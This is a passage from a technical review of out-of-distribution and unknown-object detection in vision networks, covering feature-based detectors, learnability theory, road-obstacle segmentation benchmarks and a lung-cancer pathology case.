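The third prediction has the most practical value. If detection depends on recognising what is familiar, a network that represents the known classes in more detail should detect new ones better. Dietterich and Guyer took 10 known and 10 unseen classes from CIFAR-100 and trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. The second network learned a separate label for each of the 80, but the detection score used only the logits of the 10 known classes. AUROC was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second. More of the second network's features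 responded to only a few of the images. New classes still activated fewer of its features than known classes did, and Mahalanobis distance on this network had an AUROC of only 58.8%.

Dietterich and Guyer also predict, but did not test, that a system will miss a new object when a familiar one is in the same picture, because the familiar object activates all the expected features and keeps the maximum logit high. In the road example, a pedestrian standing next to a deer would still produce a logit of about 8. A strong network accepted the photograph of a flying fox in front of oranges as a picture of oranges, which fits this prediction, but one picture is weak evidence. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

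They compare the networks with kittens that two researchers raised in 1970 among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. The comparison suggests that a visual system can't represent variation it wasn't exposed to while developing, but a network trained on 1,000 varied classes has been exposed to much more variation than the kittens were.

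Some evidence from large networks goes against the hypothesis. The unknown objects that fooled Cruz and colleagues' large transformer strongly activated features that the real class barely used, but the logit did not reflect this difference. According to *COSTARR*, this happens because a feature whose weight for "pedestrian" is near zero adds almost nothing to that logit, however active it is. If the network has a feature for antlers, the weighting may remove its signal. *COSTARR* therefore recommends that detectors use the features both before and after the weighting.

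The two accounts are compatible if they describe different scores and networks. Dietterich and Guyer analyzed the maximum logit of a network with eight known classes, and training such a network does little to produce features for anything else. A network with 1,000 classes has learned features for many parts and materials, and a new object may activate them in an unexpected combination. Reading the features directly helps in that case, but it can't reveal a property that no feature encodes.

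### How much the features contain

To find out whether the information is missing or just unused, Garrepalli built two kinds of oracle, both with help that no deployed detector would have:

- An **oracle detector** learns to separate known from unseen classes using labelled examples of both, but it receives only the network's features.
- An **oracle representation** comes from a network that trained on the unseen classes as well as the known ones.

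If the oracle detector does well on ordinary features, those features contain the information needed to detect the new class, and a better score might use it. Otherwise, the features need to improve.

Garrepalli used a ResNet-34 with 6 known and 4 unseen classes from CIFAR-10, and with 80 known and 20 unseen classes from CIFAR-100. The oracle detector was a random forest, a vote among 1,000 decision trees. Some networks had standard training, and others, called hybrid, also learned to reconstruct the picture from its features. The table shows the AUROC, using the better of two oracle versions for each dataset.

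| | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 77.6% | 78.7% | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| Oracle detector on ordinary features | 90.5% | 98.3% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Oracle detector on oracle representation | 98.7% | 99.7% | 82.2% | 85.7% |

The ordinary features contained much more information about the new classes than the maximum logit used. On CIFAR-10 with standard training, detection with the maximum logit was 12.9 points below what the features allowed, and leaving the unseen classes out of training lowered performance by a further 8.2 points.

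The hybrid networks fit the mechanism described at the start of this section. Reconstruction encourages the network to keep details that classification would discard. It raised the oracle detector's result on CIFAR-10 by almost 8 points, but the maximum logit's result by only about 1 point. Adding information to the features is therefore not enough unless the detection score also uses it.

The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. Even a network that had trained on the "unseen" classes reached only 85.7%. These networks classified the known classes with 56% to 58% accuracy, so much of the shortfall probably comes from a weak classifier rather than from the novelty of the unseen classes. Garrepalli adds that with more known classes, a new class is more likely to share features with one of them, and the shared features may obscure the new ones.

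Garrepalli concludes that researchers should concentrate on better scores, since most of the possible improvement lies there. But the oracle detector was trained on images of the classes it had to detect, so its results don't show whether a detector without those images could recover the same information.

### The right directions depend on the unknowns

Li and colleagues addressed that question on ImageNet with two ResNets and two vision transformers. Their oracle was a linear classifier that learned to separate known images from one set of unknowns by their features. They divided the error of Mahalanobis distance into parts:

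- **indistinguishable features** = 100% − AUROC of the oracle
- **irrelevant features** = AUROC of Mahalanobis distance using only the best directions − its AUROC using all directions
- **other** = whatever is left

Suppose the distance scores 75% with all directions and 87% with only the best ones, while the oracle scores 92%. Of the 25 points of error, 8 then come from indistinguishable features (100 − 92), 12 from irrelevant features (87 − 75) and 5 from other causes (92 − 87).

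Irrelevant feature directions can make a new class much harder to detect. Suppose a hypothetical deer's features lie 5 standard deviations from the pedestrian average in one direction and look like a pedestrian's in 499 others. The informative direction adds 25 to the squared distance. Pedestrians' squared distances average 500 with a standard deviation of about 32, so the extra 25 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If all directions vary independently and follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 71%. With only ten directions, including the informative one, it would be about 99%.

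Li and colleagues pooled the features of known and unknown images and found the directions along which the features varied most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number best detected that set of unknowns. Using only these directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

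On a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of its classes but made detection of iNaturalist plants and Textures much worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM also reduce the influence of some directions, but choose those directions using only images of known classes. On the vision transformers, both methods did about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance, or worse. Combining features with logits didn't consistently improve detection either.

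Describing the known classes more accurately doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Its values follow a bell curve centred on 0 for known images and one centred on 2, with the same spread, for unknowns. A detector that scores each image by its distance from the true centre of the known images has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that treats larger values as more likely to be unknown describes the known images far worse, but it reaches 92.1% because it never rejects a known image for having an unusually low value. The second detector works only if the unknowns have higher values than the known images. If the unknowns were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the first detector's would stay at 85.5%.

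Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with one that treats every direction alike, the model fitted the known ImageNet features less and less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

These results weaken Garrepalli's recommendation. Existing scores do leave information unused, but much of it lies in directions that an engineer can identify only with examples of the unknown classes. A general-purpose score has to cover all directions at once, so it detects unknowns poorly in each.

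### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues call the error from indistinguishable features irreducible, meaning that no feature-based detector could avoid it, but their experiment doesn't fully support a claim that strong. They estimate this error at over 5% on ImageNet-OOD even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data without labels.

The oracle used by Li and colleagues is linear, so it can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. If known images have a feature value near −2 or 2 and unknowns have a value near 0, half of the known images rank below the unknowns whichever direction the oracle scores as known, and its AUROC is 50%. A nearest-neighbour detector would separate these groups almost perfectly. The detector whose errors Li and colleagues were dividing up uses Mahalanobis distance, which isn't linear either, so the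 oracle's score is not a mathematical limit on that detector's performance.

In Garrepalli's results, the AUROC depended heavily on the oracle. On the same hybrid CIFAR-10 features, a random forest that learned only "known or unseen" had an AUROC of 98.3%, while one that also had to name the known class had 85.1%. The higher score proves that the features contain the information, so a low score from one oracle shows only that this oracle failed to extract it.

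The oracle also uses only one layer. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so later layers can lose information about a picture but can't add any. A difference between dogs and cats that is missing from the last layer may still be present in an earlier one, but it may be hard to use. As an earlier section reported, adding earlier layers made the bounding-box detector worse on near unknowns. That detector had to combine the layers without information about the unknown classes.

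Labelling errors probably explain a small part of the 5%. If a perfect detector gave the 655 mislabelled unknowns in ImageNet-1K's validation set the same scores as the other unknowns, its AUROC would still be about 99.3%, so these errors would account for less than 1 percentage point.

The strongest evidence that features can retain the information needed to detect a new class comes from image-text models. Their image vectors separated most of the confusable unknowns in Fi-ImageNet-1k once the detector had the unknowns' true names. These models had learned from captions covering far more than 1,000 classes, so the result is consistent with the example of the dogs and cats and shows that the limit depends on what the network learned. As in the work of Li and colleagues, the detector also needed information about what to look for.

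The 5% is therefore the error of one kind of detector on one layer. A nonlinear detector might do better, but a detector in real use will usually do worse because it has no examples of the unknown classes to learn from.

### What learning theory rules out

Fang and colleagues (2022) set out a theory of whether any method could learn to detect unknowns from images of known classes alone. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe and extend the results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

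The learner receives random known images and no unknowns. It also receives a list, usually infinite, of the pairs of distributions (one for known images, one for unknowns) that it might be facing. If a share α of test images are unknown, its risk is:

risk = (1 − α) × share of known images rejected + α × share of unknowns accepted

Detection is learnable if, with high probability, enough training images bring the risk as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk. In the **uniform** version, the same number of images is enough for every pair on the list. In the weaker **non-uniform** version, the number may depend on the pair, and the learner must itself determine when to stop.

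If known and unknown images can be identical, no detector can avoid all errors. Detection can remain impossible even if they never coincide, because any set of pedestrian pictures, however large, leaves gaps between them. Those gaps could contain more pedestrians or unknown objects. The same training set could arise in either case, and no single rule works for both. Fang and colleagues proved this for uniform learning with a restricted set of detection rules. Garov and Chaudhuri proved it for non-uniform learning with no restriction on the rules, which disproved one of the earlier paper's conjectures.

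Further assumptions can rule out such worlds. The table gives the main cases from Garov and Chaudhuri. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown images never coincide | impossible | impossible |
| A gap wider than some fixed distance τ separates them | possible | possible if the known images lie in a region of limited size |
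| They never coincide, and the density of either group changes smoothly | possible | possible under the same condition |
| They never coincide, and the known images fill a convex region | impossible in two or more dimensions | impossible in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the known images are spread out with a density | possible | impossible, even if the region is of limited size |

The learning procedure behind most of the positive results accepts an image only if every pair on the list that fits the training data rules out an unknown there. With a gap of τ between known and unknown images, the procedure accepts any image within τ of a training image, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. Smoothness also helps, because a smooth density can't drop suddenly from high to zero, so there is no room for unknowns in the middle of a dense group of known images.

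The guarantees may require impractically many training images. If the known features filled a ball of radius 2τ in 512 dimensions, covering it to within a distance τ would take at least 2⁵¹² images. Real features occupy a much smaller part of the space, but nobody knows τ in advance, and checking that a gap separates known from unknown classes requires examples of the unknown classes.

The gap between known and new classes also has to exist in the data the detector uses. Dogs and cats differ in their pixels, but the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks appears to give them overlapping features. If the overlap is complete, a detector that uses only those features is no longer guaranteed to recognise dogs as new, however many cat pictures it stores.

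Both papers leave room for detection to work in practice. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, notes that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for several practical cases. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems also require success on every pair in the list, including the hardest, whereas a road system only has to handle the one it encounters. They still establish that every working detector relies on an assumption about where unknowns lie, and that known images alone can't confirm that assumption.

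### Whether larger models close the gap

Training can change where unknowns lie in feature space, so some researchers expect larger models with broader pretraining to solve the problem. Li and colleagues disagree, but they acknowledge that several earlier studies found reliable improvements from scale, and their own measurements show the same trend. With the maximum logit, ResNet-18 accepted 84.6% of the unknowns in ImageNet-OOD, a large CLIP model 68.5%, and DINOv2 ViT-G/14 44.8%.

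Across twelve models of increasing size, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly, and a large gap remained between the oracle and the best of six ordinary detectors. Using examples of the unknown classes to choose the right feature directions would have closed much of that gap, so irrelevant features were still a problem in the larger models.

Some of the improvement may also come from exposure to the test classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection generally improved with accuracy, but results varied more among models above about 75% accuracy. Models first trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's unknown classes, detected those classes noticeably better than other models with nearly the same accuracy.

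Supporters of large-scale pretraining can argue that such exposure is what makes it useful, since a developer who wants a road system to reject deer doesn't mind if the network saw deer in pretraining. The experiment with 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes also supports broader training, because the extra classes improved detection of 10 classes that neither network had trained on. Li and colleagues call extensive pretraining over many classes useful but insufficient.

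The results for DINOv3-7B limit how far this reply applies. Its pretraining images probably included many objects like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, yet even its best detector accepted nearly two thirds of them as known. Because the model learned without labels, it may have encoded the differences between similar objects without any indication of which ones matter to people. The main obstacle for a small network with three known classes is probably missing information, but for a very large network it seems to be identifying which information to use, and a bigger training set alone does not solve that.

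A fair test of scale would need unseen classes that are absent from the pretraining images, which is very hard to verify among more than a billion images. Dietterich and Guyer mention hoverboards and electric unicycles as vehicles that appeared on roads after engineers had built their classifiers. Products launched after the last pretraining image was taken would be new to every model in the comparison.

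## Finding unknown objects within a street scene

A road camera captures a whole street, so the software has to find an object, such as a deer, before it can judge whether the object's class is new. Two kinds of network locate objects. An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. This is the standard name, but the detectors in earlier sections only score images. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, car or sky.

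### How an object detector loses a deer

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, describe how researchers attach a post-hoc detector to an object detector:

1. The network produces many candidate boxes, usually about 1,000, with a score for each known class.
2. It discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, normally the one that gives the best results on known classes.
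3. Many networks then remove boxes that largely repeat a better one.
4. The post-hoc detector computes a detection score for each remaining box from its logits or features.

The network may box the deer and label it a pedestrian with high confidence. It may box the deer with low confidence, in which case step 2 discards the box and the deer counts as background. Or no candidate box may fit the deer. Training encourages the last two errors because the network learns to find known classes and ignore everything else.

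Step 4 scores boxes, and only the first error leaves one, so even a perfect detection score can't reject a deer that has no box.

AUROC doesn't account for objects that the detector ignores. In the usual test, researchers trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on the driving dataset BDD100k and then ran it on images of other kinds of objects. In one set, 59% of the images had no box above the threshold. The researchers computed AUROC only from the boxes in the other 41%, so the ignored objects didn't lower the score.

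### Reading the features of a box

*VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, trains an object detector to be less certain about unfamiliar regions without using any pictures of unknowns. It works on the feature vector of each box, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each known class.
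2. Draw points from the unlikely outer region of each Gaussian. These "virtual outliers" are only feature vectors, with no picture behind them.
3. Train the network on its ordinary task and, at the same time, to separate real objects from virtual outliers by their energy scores.
4. In use, convert the energy of each predicted box into a probability that the object is known.

The virtual outliers lie around the known classes, so the developer doesn't have to guess which unknown objects will appear. But if a deer's features fall well inside the pedestrian Gaussian, this method doesn't train the network to reject it.

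*SAFE* (2022) reads features from earlier layers of the network instead, and a small second network labels each box as known or unknown. Both methods score only boxes the object detector has already predicted.

### Counting the objects with no box

To count ignored objects, researchers need the true outline of every unknown. A predicted box usually counts as a match if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 50%. IoU is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. The main measures are:

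- **Unknown recall** = unknown objects with a matching box labelled "unknown" / all labelled unknown objects
- **Absolute open-set error (AOSE)** = the number of unknowns that the system labels as a known class
- **Wilderness impact (WI)** = boxes that give an unknown a known label / all other boxes with a known label

Researchers usually compute WI at the threshold where the system finds 80% of known objects. If the system draws 80 correct boxes at that threshold, 20 wrong boxes that don't involve unknowns, and 5 boxes that label unknowns as cars, WI is 5/100, or 5%. The 5 extra boxes lower precision from 80% to 76%. Adding more known objects to the test lowers WI even if the system makes the same mistakes on unknowns.

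AOSE depends on the number of unknowns in the test, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by that number. The table uses their results for networks trained on BDD100k and tested on unknowns from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Object detector and score | AUROC | Labelled unknown | Labelled as a known class | No matching box |
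|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, energy | 72.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Faster R-CNN trained with VOS, energy | 84.8% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| RT-DETR, maximum softmax | 79.4% | 11.8% | 15.4% | 72.8% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |

VOS raised AUROC by more than 12 points, but the share of unknowns found rose by less than 2 points. On RT-DETR, a newer transformer, Mahalanobis distance correctly identified nearly every unknown that had a box, but three quarters of the unknowns still went undetected, mostly because they had no box.

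Even the 99.1% probably makes performance look better than it is. The known objects come from dashboard cameras and the unknowns from ordinary photographs, so a feature-based score may respond to the difference in source. This difference may also make the networks miss more objects than they would on a road. Lowering the confidence threshold would keep more boxes but cause more false alarms.

Detectors find unseen classes more easily when they resemble known ones, the reverse of the pattern in image classification. With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC as known classes, Faster R-CNN with the GEN score found 26.1% of unknown objects in COCO that resembled known classes ("near" unknowns) and 11.0% of those that resembled them less ("far" unknowns). A bear, for example, looks enough like a dog for the detector to draw a box around it, but the resemblance also makes the detector more likely to label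 it "dog". The system gave a known label to 14.3% of near unknowns and 8.7% of far ones.

### Keeping the boxes that the network would discard

A system can recover some of the missing objects by scoring boxes before it throws them away. NAN-SPOT, the method that Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, introduce, estimates whether a box contains an object of any kind. It starts with a number computed from the network's last hidden layer, the negative-aware norm:

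norm = sum of the absolute activations / number of positive activations

The activations 2, 0, 0 and 4 have a norm of 6/2 = 3. Four activations of 1.5 have the same sum but a norm of 6/4 = 1.5, so a few strong activations give a higher value than many weak ones.

This norm separates unknown objects from background better than the network's confidence does, but it is also high for tiny fragments and for boxes at the edge of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a random forest the norm, the confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the image edges. The forest learns to separate objects from background using about 400 images with labelled known and unknown objects. The system then sorts each box as follows:

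- high confidence: a known object
- low confidence but probably an object: an unknown
- probably not an object: background

Zhang and colleagues also made a test set, COCO-Open, because existing sets left many unknown objects unlabelled. It has 890 images with 4,943 known and 1,853 unknown objects. The first results column gives average precision on the known classes. Unknown recall is averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%, so it is stricter than in the previous table.

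| System | Known classes | Unknown recall | WI | AOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 45.7% | 13.5% | 7.42 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 49.9% | 9.6% | 7.32 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 48.4% | 37.6% | 7.03 | 1,855 |
| Hyp-OW | 48.6% | 37.5% | 5.96 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 49.3% | 39.2% | 4.88 | 308 |

The WI values only make sense as percentages. OW-DETR's AOSE is about twice the number of unknown objects, so the count must include more than one box for some objects.

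NAN-SPOT's clearest advantage is mislabelling far fewer unknowns. Its lead in recall is under 2 points, and labelled examples of unknowns helped it. The hidden-layer norm contributes less than the method's name suggests, since recall is still 37.4% without it. Removing the confidence lowers recall further, to 34.7%.

*Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a system can inflate recall too, by predicting a huge number of unknown boxes, and therefore allows at most 100 per image. Zhang and colleagues also keep 100.

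### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network has no boxes to lose, because it gives every pixel a class. It can still label a ladder "road". Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that earlier methods look for unusual textures and therefore miss ordinary things in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. Their method has five steps:

1. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, divides the image into overlapping soft masks and gives each mask a probability for every known class.
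2. For each pixel and class, the method multiplies the strength of each mask at that pixel by the mask's probability for the class, then adds the products. The pixel's anomaly score is 1 minus the highest total.
3. It marks patches of the image with an anomaly score above 0.1 as suspicious.
4. A small extra layer combines each patch's features with those of nearby patches. A set of learned vectors, called queries, then collects information from the suspicious patches only.
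5. The queries produce the final outlines of the obstacles.

Suppose one mask has a 97% probability of being road, and the other masks have a negligible effect on the score. On a patch of clear asphalt, where the mask's strength is 0.98, the anomaly score is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.05, too low to flag the patch. If a fallen ladder reduces the strength to 0.40, the score rises to 0.61 and the queries read the patch. But if the ladder is so thin and distant that the strength stays at 0.98, the queries can't read that patch directly, which limits how well the second stage can correct the first stage's error, as with the boxes.

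Mu and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and train only the added parts. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of Cityscapes pictures onto the road, then removed images that looked physically impossible. They also trained on older synthetic images, so the method depends on known unknowns.

LARAD uses a single network to save time. *OoDDINO* (2025) instead passes suspicious regions to a second, much larger model that redraws their outlines. Mu and colleagues consider this approach too slow for a vehicle.

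### How a good pixel score can hide a missed obstacle

Researchers score these methods on pixels, with the obstacle as the class to find:

- **Pixel average precision (AP)** is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the method flags.
- **Pixel FPR@95** is the share of ordinary pixels that the method flags when it catches 95% of obstacle pixels. This reverses the direction used for whole images, where FPR@95 counts accepted unknowns.

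Pixel-level metrics can look nearly perfect even when a method misses an entire obstacle. For example, an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels might contain a nearby mattress that covers 19,600 pixels and a more distant brick that covers 400. A method that gives every mattress pixel a high anomaly score but treats the brick as asphalt would detect 98% of the obstacle pixels. If it flagged no ordinary pixels, its pixel FPR@95 would be 0% and its AP at least 98%, although it had missed one of the two obstacles. A low false-alarm rate can also mislead, because 0.1% of the ordinary pixels in this image would cover about five times the area of the brick.

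Component-level measures count obstacles instead. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, treat each connected group of obstacle pixels as one component. They compare it with all the flagged groups that touch it:

overlap = pixels in both / pixels in either, leaving out those that belong to another real obstacle

The method has found the obstacle if this overlap exceeds a threshold τ. A flagged group is a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on a real obstacle is τ or less. Then:

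component F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

In the example, the method found one obstacle, missed one and raised no false alarm, so F1 is 2/3, or 67%. Chan and colleagues average F1 over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Their first results show the same gap on real images. On a set with 388 obstacles, the best method, maximized entropy, had a pixel FPR@95 of 0.8% and an AP of 85.1%. Even with the most lenient τ, it missed 136 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms. The pixel and obstacle figures use different anomaly thresholds, and a vehicle might still brake for an obstacle counted as missed because the method outlined it badly. Another method, embedding density, missed 145 obstacles but raised 10,972 false alarms, about 34 per image.

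Mahalanobis distance missed 293 of the 388. Chan and colleagues explain that its averages come from Cityscapes, so it also flags unfamiliar road surfaces as anomalous. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues had already found in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) that intermediate features contain useful information about unknown objects, but that changes in appearance can cause errors in methods that use those features.

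### Current results on road images

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two parts. RoadAnomaly21 contains full street scenes, and the task is to find anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. In RoadObstacle21, the task is to find any object on the road ahead, known or unknown, and anything beyond the road is excluded from the evaluation. The labels are private, so researchers submit their methods' predictions to a server.

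The softmax row comes from Chan and colleagues. The VL-Anomaly row comes from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026). VL-Anomaly combines the segmentation network's confidence with the similarity between the image and the names of known classes. Mu and colleagues compiled the other rows. Each cell shows AP, then pixel FPR@95.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
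|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0% / 72.0% | 15.7% / 16.6% |
| UNO | 96.3% / 2.0% | 93.2% / 0.20% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 0.07% |
| OoDDINO | 85.6% / 7.7% | 94.5% / 0.05% |
| UEM | 95.6% / 4.7% | 94.4% / 0.10% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% / 54.3% | 88.9% / 0.30% |
| VL-Anomaly | 95.1% / 3.5% | 91.0% / 0.60% |
| LARAD | 96.6% / 2.5% | 90.6% / 0.07% |

Methods designed for street scenes perform far better than the softmax score. LARAD has the highest AP on full scenes, but on road obstacles, the more practical task, it beats only PixOOD among the newer methods. LARAD also starts from a large network pretrained with DINOv2, so its results may not be due entirely to its new layers.

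Mu and colleagues report only pixel measures, so their results don't show how many of the 388 obstacles LARAD misses. The ranking could differ on component measures. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity (2024)* reports that its method, ContMAV, came first on the leaderboard for pixel FPR@95 and mean component F1, but fourth for AP.

The Static part of Fishyscapes contains pasted objects, and the Lost & Found part contains real obstacles. LARAD reached 98.0% AP with a pixel FPR@95 of 0.04% on Static, but 77.8% and 11.6% on Lost & Found. PixOOD, the weakest of the newer methods on RoadAnomaly21, reached 93.6% and 0.5% on Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues say that LARAD's reliance on scene layout makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. Training on objects moved from one place to another may also have helped it on Static.

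Results on Lost & Found are hard to compare between papers. Mu and colleagues report an AP of 36.6% for SML, an older method, while *OoDDINO* reports 22.7%. The papers may have used different images or different versions of the method.

### How closely the datasets resemble real roads

Chan and colleagues report the sizes and the numbers of scenes and object types below, except those for Static, which come from Blum and colleagues. Size is the average share of the image that one obstacle covers.

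| Dataset | Images | Scenes | Object types | Size | Conditions | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 4.12% | clear, snow | real |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | 0.10% | clear, snow, night | real |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 public, 275 hidden | 12 | 7 | 0.13% | clear | real |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 public, 1,000 hidden | Cityscapes streets | 12 | varies | clear, artificial fog | pasted |

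RoadAnomaly21 has the most varied scenes, but its objects are about 40 times as large in the image as those in RoadObstacle21, which makes them easier to find. On a fast road, a vehicle has to react while an obstacle is still distant and small. RoadObstacle21 includes obstacles at several distances, but the results above pool them, so they don't show how far away a method can detect something as small as a brick.

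The 327 images of RoadObstacle21 come from only eight scenes in Switzerland and Germany. Their obstacles include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues excluded another 85 images, taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, from their experiments because they differed too much from the rest. Lost & Found shows small residential streets, industrial areas and car parks in Germany, all in clear weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, a benchmark with more varied weather and more complicated driving scenes, to fill some of these gaps.

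Static avoids the difficulty of finding real obstacles by pasting animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions. Blum and colleagues adjusted the objects to match the images but did not adapt shadows or lighting. A method could therefore score well by detecting that an object was pasted in, which is one reason they included Lost & Found.

Every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains an unknown object, and Blum and colleagues removed the Lost & Found images that had none. These tests therefore don't measure how often a method would raise a false alarm when no unknown object is in view, which is the case for most of the time a vehicle is on the road.

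## The case for feature-based detectors in safety-critical vision

Engineers who build safety-critical vision systems usually already have a working classifier. Retraining it can change its predictions on known classes such as cars, trucks and pedestrians, so the team has to repeat all its tests on those classes. A feature-based detector avoids this retesting because it doesn't change the classifier.

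### What engineers gain

The best-supported claim for feature-based detectors is that they can be added without retraining the classifier. When the system accepts an object, it returns the same label it would have returned without the detector. A team can replace the detector while the classifier stays in service, or run two detectors side by side and compare their alarms. But retraining the classifier changes its features, even if its accuracy stays the same, so the team then has to refit the detector and set its threshold again.

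Refitting a monitor can be quick. Yahiaoui and colleagues built their bounding-box monitor for CIFAR-100 in about 60 seconds. Running the training images through the network took 46 seconds, clustering took 14, and computing the boxes took less than 0.1. Testing the refitted monitor takes much longer, because someone has to check it against suitable unknowns.

The detector also adds little computation, at least on small images. Scoring the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images added 0.8 seconds to the network's 4 seconds, an increase of 20%, or 0.08 milliseconds per image. A vehicle's computer handles larger images and can't wait for thousands of them to accumulate, so engineers have to measure the delay again on their own hardware.

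Fitting a feature-based detector takes only known images, but choosing its settings can require assumptions about future unknowns. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune their settings on unknowns, and they argue that the settings have little effect. The choice of layers is an exception, since on CIFAR-100 adding earlier layers improved detection of far unknowns but worsened detection of near ones. Being able to read any layer is useful, but an engineer who picks the layers is guessing which kind of unknown the system will meet.

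### When the monitor and the classifier fail together

A second check is most valuable when it misses different objects from the first. Suppose 100 unknown objects appear, the classifier's confidence threshold wrongly accepts 20 of them, and a separate monitor also accepts 20. About 4 unknowns get past both if the two fail independently, compared with 20 if they fail on the same objects.

A monitor that reads the classifier's features can't be fully independent of it. If a deer and a pedestrian produce the same feature vector, the monitor can't distinguish them either. The classifier and monitor also share a camera, so if mud on the lens hides the deer, both will miss it.

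*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a monitor can lose this way. The experiment used microscope scans of tumour tissue, and the known classes were the two most common subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. A classifier with only these two classes labels any other cancer as one of them, so a patient could get the wrong treatment.

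A large pretrained network called TITAN turned each scan into a vector of 768 numbers. Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the vectors of 1,293 lung-cancer scans and attached the usual post-hoc detectors to it. Their own detector, ZIO, skips the ResNet-18:

1. For each known class, take the TITAN vector of one example scan and the vector of the class's written name.
2. Average the two and scale the result to length 1.
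3. Score a new scan by its highest cosine similarity to any of these averages.

They also tested a version that uses the example scan without the name. The table shows FPR@95, the share of unknown scans that each method accepts.

| Unknown scans | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | One example scan per class | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer | 84.2% | 33.3% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Colon cancer | 85.3% | 30.6% | 24.3% | 6.6% |
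| Breast cancer | 82.3% | 41.6% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Pancreatic cancer, first collection | 79.0% | 51.1% | 26.2% | 18.9% |
| Pancreatic cancer, second collection | 79.4% | 33.0% | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Scans with a different type of stain | 76.5% | 52.5% | 16.6% | 0.1% |

The two middle columns give the most informative comparison. Mahalanobis distance accepted more unknowns in every row than a method given one scan per class, even though it used the features of a classifier trained on 1,293 scans. Its AUROC was slightly better on breast cancer, though. Both methods started from the same TITAN vectors, so the ResNet-18 probably lost information about other cancers when it was trained to separate two. Mahalanobis distance also accepted more than half of the scans with a different stain, which a person would notice immediately.

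Part of the gap may come from the choice of classifier. ResNet-18 is designed for images, and here it received a list of numbers reshaped into a strip one pixel high. A simpler classifier might have kept more of the information.

ZIO also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on the pretrained network. When Kahya and colleagues replaced TITAN with CONCH, a network that reads each scan in small patches, ZIO accepted 80% of the colon cancers from one collection, 43% from a second and 19% from a third. With TITAN, it accepted 6%, 22% and 7%. ZIO's results also vary with the example scan chosen. Over 30 random choices, its result on the first pancreatic collection had a standard deviation of 13 points.

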